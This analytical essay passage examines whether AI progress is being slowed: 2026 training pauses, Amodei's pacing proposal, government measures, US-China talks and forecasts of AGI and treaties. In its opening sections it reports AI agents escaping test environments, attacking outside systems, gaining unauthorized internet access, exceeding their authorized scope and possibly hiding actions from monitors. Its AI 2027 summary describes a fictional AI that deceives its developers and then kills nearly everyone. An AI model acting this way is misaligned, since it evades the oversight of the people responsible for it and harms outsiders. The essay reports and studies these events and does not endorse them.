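Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training within months, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems without permission. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability,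 the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models altogether. The table lists the training pauses the two companies disclosed.

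| Company | What it stopped | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, by mid-August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | August 28 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | After several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | October 1, after 11 days |

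The August pause was partial. Smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI started releasing Astra to selected customers on September 3, less than four weeks after its warning about the model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described its own pause, during which it also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

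OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and the safety group Redwood Research said that an earlier review had also found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its tests had found no easy, hidden route to the internet. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to pause, what counted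 as a fix and when to resume training.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. The launches show that a company that pauses training can expect its competitors to bring out new products in the meantime. They do not prove that Anthropic and Google kept training while OpenAI had stopped, because both had presumably trained these models earlier.

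The safeguards that remained after the pauses may have slowed OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's computing, and its computing supply grew 2.5-fold a year, as that of the leading clusters has, making up the difference would take ln 1.2 / ln 2.5, or about 0.2 years. That is about ten weeks, compared with 25 days for the two training pauses combined. The actual delay would be shorter, because OpenAI monitors only part of its work. It would also happen only once, because a fixed percentage overhead doesn't reduce the rate at which available computing grows.

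OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned a public release in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up sales and attention by shelving the release. But it kept the model, and a software explosion depends most on what the company does with such a model internally.

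These decisions count against the strictest reading of Vinge's argument, in which no one facing competition can stop for any reason. OpenAI stopped twice in one summer and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". But each time it stopped to fix a fault and intended to resume. None of these pauses lasted long enough to show whether a company would stay stopped while a rival moved well ahead.

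### A proposal to slow everyone

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an industry-wide slowdown that September, seven months after his company dropped its pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. He added that "Progress will still seem fast". He had changed his mind because of the growing use of AI to build its successors and the summer's incidents. Dropping the pledge and proposing the slowdown both make sense for a company that would prefer mutual restraint but fears holding back alone.

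The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* details the three steps of his plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to check whether it did what it claimed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, a step Amodei expected to be much harder.

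Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If those levels are two years away at the current pace, developers would have to work at two thirds of that pace from now on to gain one year, and at half of it to gain two. If the levels are one year away, the same gains would require half the current pace and a third of it. So the longer companies wait, the more they would have to slow down. OpenAI's two training pauses would make up about 7 per cent of one extra year, even if all its progress had stopped during them.

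Altman agreed the same weekend that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect customers and potential victims of misuse, but it would not stop an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

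Rivals therefore matched the part of the plan that makes a slowdown easier to verify. Evaluators do not slow progress by themselves, but they could give each company better reason to believe that another has slowed. The second step, a limit on the rate of progress, would test whether the companies are willing to give anything up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse and writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In his view, technologies develop toward whatever makes money, and regulation changes what makes money. His objection also applies to Amodei's second step, because leading companies that agree among themselves how fast to go are consenting on behalf of everyone else, and a leader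 has its own reasons to want to preserve the current order.

Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken toward them. He argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them, and rejects the comparison to a dice roll with fixed odds. His argument is mostly about how people build AI, though it resembles the consent claim. He assumes that many actors can build it. His position is close to that of Vinge, who also thought people could influence how a singularity happens.

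In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to show rivals how to behave responsibly. Other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because recruits ask about them, but they also copy its speed, and he does not think the safety practices are good enough to make up for that. Amodei's best reply is that a company that dropped out would have no practices for others to copy. Mowshowitz partly answers this by pointing out that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second place.

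### What governments did

The American government showed in the summer of 2026 that it could interrupt access to a leading model. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and divide it into restricted tiers. Because the government restricted both companies, neither could gain for long from the other's restrictions. An authority over all the competitors can therefore remove the main obstacle to restraint, but the government did so only for weeks and only after the companies had built the models.

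President Trump nevertheless opposes slowing AI. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In November Trump said that the United States opposed any global regulation and anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, but that people had to be careful with it. His administration is therefore willing to restrict particular models on security grounds, but not to limit progress generally.

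The voluntary agreement that Trump and six companies signed in September reflects this position. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They accepted internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI.

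The European Union has more formal power. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that had to withdraw a model would lose European customers. But the Act mainly covers models offered in Europe, so it would do little about a model that an American company used only for its own research.

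American states have acted while Congress has not. California's governor vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, then signed a weaker law a year later. That law requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The European rules mostly do not cover such internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. So legislators wanted to keep their power to regulate, but the California and New York laws require developers to disclose information and do not limit how capable a model may become.

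#### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This is the longest-lasting measure of the period, but it aims to slow only one country. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on chips, so the restrictions did have an effect. But they have not been consistent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the government has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

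Export controls show that a government will interfere with AI progress for years when the harm falls mostly on a rival. They could also make it safer for the United States to slow down, because a larger lead would let it do so without falling behind. Amodei favors tighter controls for this reason and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake.

But this makes an agreement with China harder. Romero reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance through technological barriers. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. China has little reason to accept a joint slowdown that would keep it behind the United States, which in turn has little reason to accept one that would let China catch up.

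#### The talks with China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) covered the announcement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the White House wrote about "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council about AI.

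Before traveling to China for the November summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not present the talks as a way to slow development, and he expected competition to continue.

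Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, they extended their countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. But VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, and "taking part" could mean anything from planning an attack to approving a machine's recommendation in seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions people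 must make.

The meeting therefore produced a promise about delegation but no announced limit on development. The incident channel may matter more in the long run. If governments tell each other when an AI system gets out of control, each learns about the other's program and the technology's dangers, and mutual restraint depends on both. But neither government has agreed to inspections, and a country can leave its most embarrassing incidents out of its reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly summit at which AI chips remained one of the main disputes, with another meeting between the leaders expected in Miami in December.

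Some American politicians want much more. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November warning against a "handover" of society to AI, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and wrote that this could not wait until 2027. Wang asked researchers to depart from the "default path", which implies that he thinks they can. Because he runs AI at a company on that path, he has more power to depart from it than almost anyone he was addressing.

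### Resistance to data centers

People with no influence over AI companies can still oppose the data centers those companies need. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, tracks this opposition in the United States. In its first count, published in 2025, it found that opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. From April to June 2025 alone, it counted 20 projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents or state officials had blocked or delayed. That was two thirds of the projects it was tracking.

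The amounts are large even compared with the roughly $410 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. A developer may announce a ten-billion-dollar site that would take many years to build, or propose the same data center in several towns and build only one. Data Center Watch also concentrates on places where people are protesting, so two thirds is not the failure rate of data centers in general.

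In the first count, delayed projects were worth about two and a half times as much as blocked ones, and even a blocked project can move. Suppose a company applies to four towns, each 80 per cent likely to refuse. If the towns decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so the company has about a 59 per cent chance of finding a site. A state that refuses on behalf of all its towns is harder to avoid, and a country is harder still, but companies can also build abroad.

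Most opponents of data centers care about electricity prices, water, noise and farmland. They can stop a data center without having any opinion on superintelligence, and a company can often win them over with cheaper power or a quieter building. In Memphis, residents and civil rights groups fought the gas turbines that xAI used to power Colossus and drew attention to the pollution, but the company kept expanding in the area.

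Control over electricity may still give the public more influence than any open letter has, because a grid operator can refuse to connect a company rather than just ask it to stop. Texas claimed some authority of this kind in a 2025 law, which requires new users that need at least 75 megawatts to be ready to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. These cuts would last for hours and are meant to protect the grid, not to slow AI. A state that wanted to slow AI could use similar powers for longer, though it would lose investment to neighbors that did not.

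### Whether any curve bent

If these attempts had slowed AI substantially, the measured trends might show it. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 17 points in the roughly 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the recent trend at 14 to 15 points a year, so frontier models improved at their usual rate or slightly faster.

This comparison cannot show whether the pauses worked, because only the last few weeks of the 13 months it covers included any pause. OpenAI was already testing Astra by August 7, so most of the work behind its score came before the August pause, and the September pause began after its release.

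The pauses were also too short to be visible in the index. At 15 points a year, a complete halt of two weeks would leave the score 0.6 points below its trend, and one of 25 days would leave it 1.0 below. Epoch's scores for a single model have differed by 0.4 points between editions of its table. New models also arrive at irregular intervals, so the best score jumps and then stays flat until the next jump, whether or not anyone has paused. The index tracks only the best model from any company, so if OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not, the score could keep rising at its usual rate.

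A larger slowdown would eventually be obvious. If every leading company had halved its pace on October 1, 2026, the index would be only about 2 points below its trend by the end of the year, which could be chance. By October 2027 it would be more than 7 points below, far too much for noise or release timing to explain.

Even then, a bend would not prove that people had chosen restraint. After the 2023 letter no leading laboratory announced a pause, yet rivals took about a year to overtake GPT-4. Someone who looked only at the best public score might have concluded that the letter had worked, when the other companies were still catching up. Someone could also wrongly conclude that a real pause had no effect. The speedup that METR found at Anthropic covers August to October 2026, although the company had paused some of its training that summer, but progress might have been even faster without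 the pause.

To tell whether a slowdown came from restraint or technical difficulty, analysts would need to know which training runs companies canceled and which models they withheld. The companies hold most of that information, but evaluators embedded in them could collect it. A slowdown that these evaluators confirmed at several laboratories would be much better evidence than a dip in a public chart.

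## How forecasters allow for resistance

Many forecasters who publish dates for advanced AI assume that nobody will try to stop it. Like Chalmers's premises, which he qualifies with "absent defeaters", their dates are estimates of when people could build it. Other dates are meant to account for the chance of a ban, a war or a public refusal, but forecasters rarely publish their estimate of that chance.

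The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, admitted in August 2026 that it had not been clear whether its forecast dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but its forecasters had hardly thought about the matter, and some had assumed there would be no slowdown. The group has now decided that all its forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

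One of their methods makes little allowance for refusal. It predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI already makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

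This calculation does not account for a decision to stop. If companies halted for a year, the date would move by about a year. The group's full model, however, simulates training runs, partly to estimate what would happen if governments reduced the computing power available to developers. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. He did so because of possible flaws in the model and unknown obstacles, not because he expected a ban.

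In 2026, Sentinel, a forecasting team that watches for global catastrophes, published a median forecast of 2039 for superintelligence, with a range of 2028 to 2050, assuming no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or developers. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey answered under a vaguer condition, that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". That rules out a nuclear war, but respondents had to decide for themselves whether it also ruled out a treaty restricting AI.

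### Dates that may include politics

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, sets no such condition. One of its questions is when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive, meaning one that can pass a Turing test, do well on a mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. Another is when the first general system will arrive, which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. If governments banned the necessary research, both systems would arrive later, so a careful forecaster has to allow for a ban.

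A company's willingness to publish also affects the forecast date. Metaculus's *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised, tested* uses the date when someone first publicly describes the successful system, so a laboratory could have a weakly general system for months before the official date. Judges can also decide later that an existing system had qualified. This may be why the range Metaculus showed in late October began on a date already past, September 23, 2026.

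Metaculus forecasters also expect superintelligence 28 months after the first weakly general system. Adding this to their median date for that system gives January 2030, ten months before their median for a general system. This comparison is rough, because the forecasts come from different groups and medians cannot simply be added. A superintelligence might also fail the test for a general system because it could not assemble a model car. The headline date for "general AI" is therefore a poor guide to when an intelligence explosion might happen.

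The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI specialists and superforecasters every month. The superforecasters earned that title mostly by making very accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts, collected between April 20 and May 11. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as a human.

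The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Experts put the chance by 2065 at 75 per cent on the same condition, or 60 per cent without it. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not around 2057. These figures don't show how much of the remaining doubt is about technology and how much is about people's decisions.

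The system must be commercially available, so a law against selling it would keep the event from happening even if a company used such a system every day to design the next one. The question therefore fits the slow transformation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect better than it fits a software explosion inside a laboratory.

The institute treated regulation differently when it asked the same panel about scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. It told forecasters to consider what AI could do, not how widely people adopted it, since regulation might prevent adoption. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) quotes this instruction and objects that even the "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found another problem. Panelists had to predict what share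 of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, and the institute reported their answers as if they were probabilities. If every panelist were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 25 per cent, even though nobody had said that rapid progress has a 25 per cent chance.

The table gives each median with what its wording implies about resistance.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Treatment of resistance |
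|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 26, 2026, about 1,800 forecasters | Weakly general AI | September 3, 2027 | No condition, so delays count |
| Metaculus, same date, about 1,900 forecasters | General AI | November 8, 2030 | No condition, so delays count |
| Metaculus, same date, 357 forecasters | Superintelligence | 28 months after weakly general AI | Delays after that point count |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026, experts | AGI on sale | 2050 | Assumes AGI by 2100, includes delays before then |
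| Forecasting Research Institute, same survey, superforecasters | AGI on sale | 2047 | The same |
| Sentinel, 2026 | Superintelligence | 2039 | Assumes no slowdown and no catastrophe |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026, Kokotajlo alone | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear then, no slowdown assumed since August |

The institute's survey included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the panel's first survey. The gap between 2027 and 2050 exists mostly because the dates are forecasts of different events, so the later dates don't show that the people who gave them expect more resistance.

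### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* tells two versions of its story, one for each choice. In both, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their most advanced AI is working against them. The news leaks and the public is furious. A small committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system, knowing that China is only months behind.

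In the "race" ending, the committee carries on with superficial fixes. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, which cooperates with people until it no longer needs them and then kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee locks the system down, brings in outside researchers and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. It also pools the computing power of other American companies so the country can slow down without losing its lead. People survive, but the committee ends up with enormous power.

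Both endings lead to superintelligence within months of each other, so neither shows a society that declines to build it. The committee's choice decides whether humanity survives, which gives it far more influence than Vinge gave the person who starts the avalanche. The scenario still resembles his view, because superintelligence arrives either way. Very few people's consent matters in it, and the public can put pressure on the committee only because of a leak.

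The race ending of AI 2027 came first, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from similar premises. Including both is therefore not a forecast that they are equally likely. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute also used scenarios in a workshop on four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and in whether laboratories and countries cooperated or competed. Experts then identified developments that could lead to each world. This approach at least treats cooperation as an uncertainty separate from how suddenly AI advances.

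Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, brings politics in at a later stage, when AI is being deployed and many people can say no. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he calls regulation a very strong argument for expecting a long gap between AGI and its effects on the wider world, and says it accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap of more than three years.

### Forecasts of a pause or a treaty

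Some forecasters have answered direct questions about restraint, and their answers vary a lot with small changes in wording. A contract on the exchange Kalshi pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. A one-day pause on a minor project would seem to be enough, but Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a price equivalent to a 13 per cent chance in early June 2026.

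*Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a stricter question on the play-money betting site Manifold, required a pause, again of any length, on *all* training runs above a certain size. In May 2025, bettors put the chance of such a pause before 2026 at 12 per cent. The table gives other estimates, including two from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* and one from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

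| Event | Where and when | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| An international pause on large training runs is in effect on January 1, 2028 | Manifold, February 2025 | 5% |
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | Metaculus, June 2026, 110 forecasters | 5% |
| The US and China are parties to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | Metaculus, August 2025, 22 forecasters | 16% |
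| The US and China sign such a treaty before 2030 | Metaculus, August 2025, 26 forecasters | 26% |
| OpenAI voluntarily pauses work on capabilities before 2027 | Manifold, February 2025 | 16% |
| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | Polymarket, October 10, 2026 | 40% |

The two questions that forecasters put at 16 and 26 per cent would resolve yes even if a treaty only monitored AI. The questions are nearly the same, and the ten-point gap may reflect the difference between signing a treaty and being bound by it, or just the small number of forecasters. Forecasters gave a treaty that limits AGI only a 5 per cent chance. They seem to think a brief halt by one company is much more likely than a lasting limit on everyone, and attempts since 2023 have so far gone the same way.

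*Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, from the economics newsletter Faster, Please!, lists the usual reasons to doubt that governments will do much: the profits at stake, polarization in Washington, competition with China and the poor record of attempts to regulate social media. It nevertheless suggested in July 2026 that prediction markets might be signaling a slowdown.

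A Metaculus forecast implies at most a 5 per cent chance that people will peacefully keep AGI from being built until 2050. In October 2025, 99 people gave a 5 per cent chance to the outcome in *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), which also requires that no major global conflict occurs. That 5 per cent includes futures in which AGI turns out to be too hard to build.

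On another question, fifteen Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if three AI laboratories constrained their capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they did not. The laboratories did not, so nobody can check the first date. A 25-month delay is worth having, but these forecasters evidently did not think that restraint by three companies would prevent AGI. The gap may understate the effect of restraint, because laboratories would be most likely to hold back if AGI already looked close.

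### Combining the two chances

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance, on technical grounds, that a singularity would arrive by a certain year if nobody interfered. To allow for resistance, a forecaster might estimate a 25 per cent chance that an effective halt begins first and lasts past that year. If the two are independent, the chance of a singularity by that year is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45 per cent.

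Technical progress and resistance to it are almost certainly not independent. Fast, visible progress makes an early singularity more likely and also gives people more reason to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026 after their agents had become capable enough to attack outside systems. Accidents could have a similar effect on governments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 62 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 70 per cent.

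Suppose a halt has a 35 per cent chance if the technology is on course to arrive in time, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. The overall chance of a halt is still 25 per cent (0.60 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.25). But halts are now more likely when the technology would otherwise arrive in time, so the chance of a singularity falls to 39 per cent (0.60 × 0.65).

Rapid progress could also make halts less likely, if it mainly attracts money and alarms rivals, or if outsiders cannot see it. A reader commenting on *Timelines to Transformative AI* argues that growing public attention makes both a surge of investment and strict regulation after a frightening incident more likely. If the chance of a halt is 15 per cent in the fast cases and 40 per cent in the slow ones, halts still total 25 per cent, but the overall chance rises to 51 per cent. Depending on how progress and halts are connected,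 a 60 per cent chance of fast progress and a 25 per cent chance of a halt are compatible with an overall chance anywhere from 35 to 60 per cent.

This also makes a forecast "conditional on no slowdown" ambiguous. In the version with the 39 per cent result, no halt occurs in 75 of every 100 futures, and a singularity arrives in 39 of those 75, or 52 per cent. That is lower than the 60 per cent chance if nobody interfered whatever the circumstances, because people were more likely to leave AI alone when it was not progressing fast. The AI Futures Project presumably means the 60 per cent, but a forecaster on a website could reasonably answer with either.

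If the chance of an effective halt is only 5 per cent, as estimated for the treaty and the international pause, these complications hardly matter. The independent calculation then gives 57 per cent instead of 60. Anyone who trusts those estimates can use the conditional dates almost unchanged. However, neither question covers other possible causes of a halt, such as an American law or a collapse in investment.

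### How good the forecasters are

Experts' technical forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared earlier predictions with what language models had achieved by that June. Domain experts had given a 21.4 per cent chance to the result the models achieved on a mathematics test, 25 per cent to their result on general knowledge and 43.5 per cent to their result on understanding long texts. Superforecasters underestimated progress even more. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

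Something similar happened in the spring 2026 survey. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, although going from 3.1 to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or about half a year at the recent pace. They may have expected a slowdown, but the published medians don't show whether they expected it for technical or political reasons.

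*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, though not by much. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the scenario. The political predictions were less accurate. The group's largest error, among the predictions it scored, was expecting AI to become more prominent in the public mind. The survey it uses has shown no increase, though the group suspects that it chose a bad measure. It also predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and given priority to acquiring computing power, but it sees no sign that this has happened.

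The traders put the chance of a pause at 13 per cent, but OpenAI's two-week halt in August, only weeks later, seems to fit the contract's terms. This is weak evidence that their estimate was too low, because events with a 13 per cent chance happen about one time in eight. Superforecasters may be better at this kind of question than at benchmarks, because they earned their reputation by predicting elections, wars and treaties. But few of those events resembled a decision to give up the most valuable technology in the world.

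Questions that end in "no" are even less informative. Suppose one forecaster gives each of four unrelated treaties to restrain AI a 5 per cent chance, another gives each of them 15 per cent, and none is signed. The first forecaster's estimates gave that outcome a probability of 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, and the second's gave it 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent. The result favors the first by only about 1.6 to 1, although the second thought each treaty was three times as likely. Around 20 unsigned treaties in a row would be needed to favor the first by about 10 to 1, and governments do not negotiate that many AI treaties in a decade.
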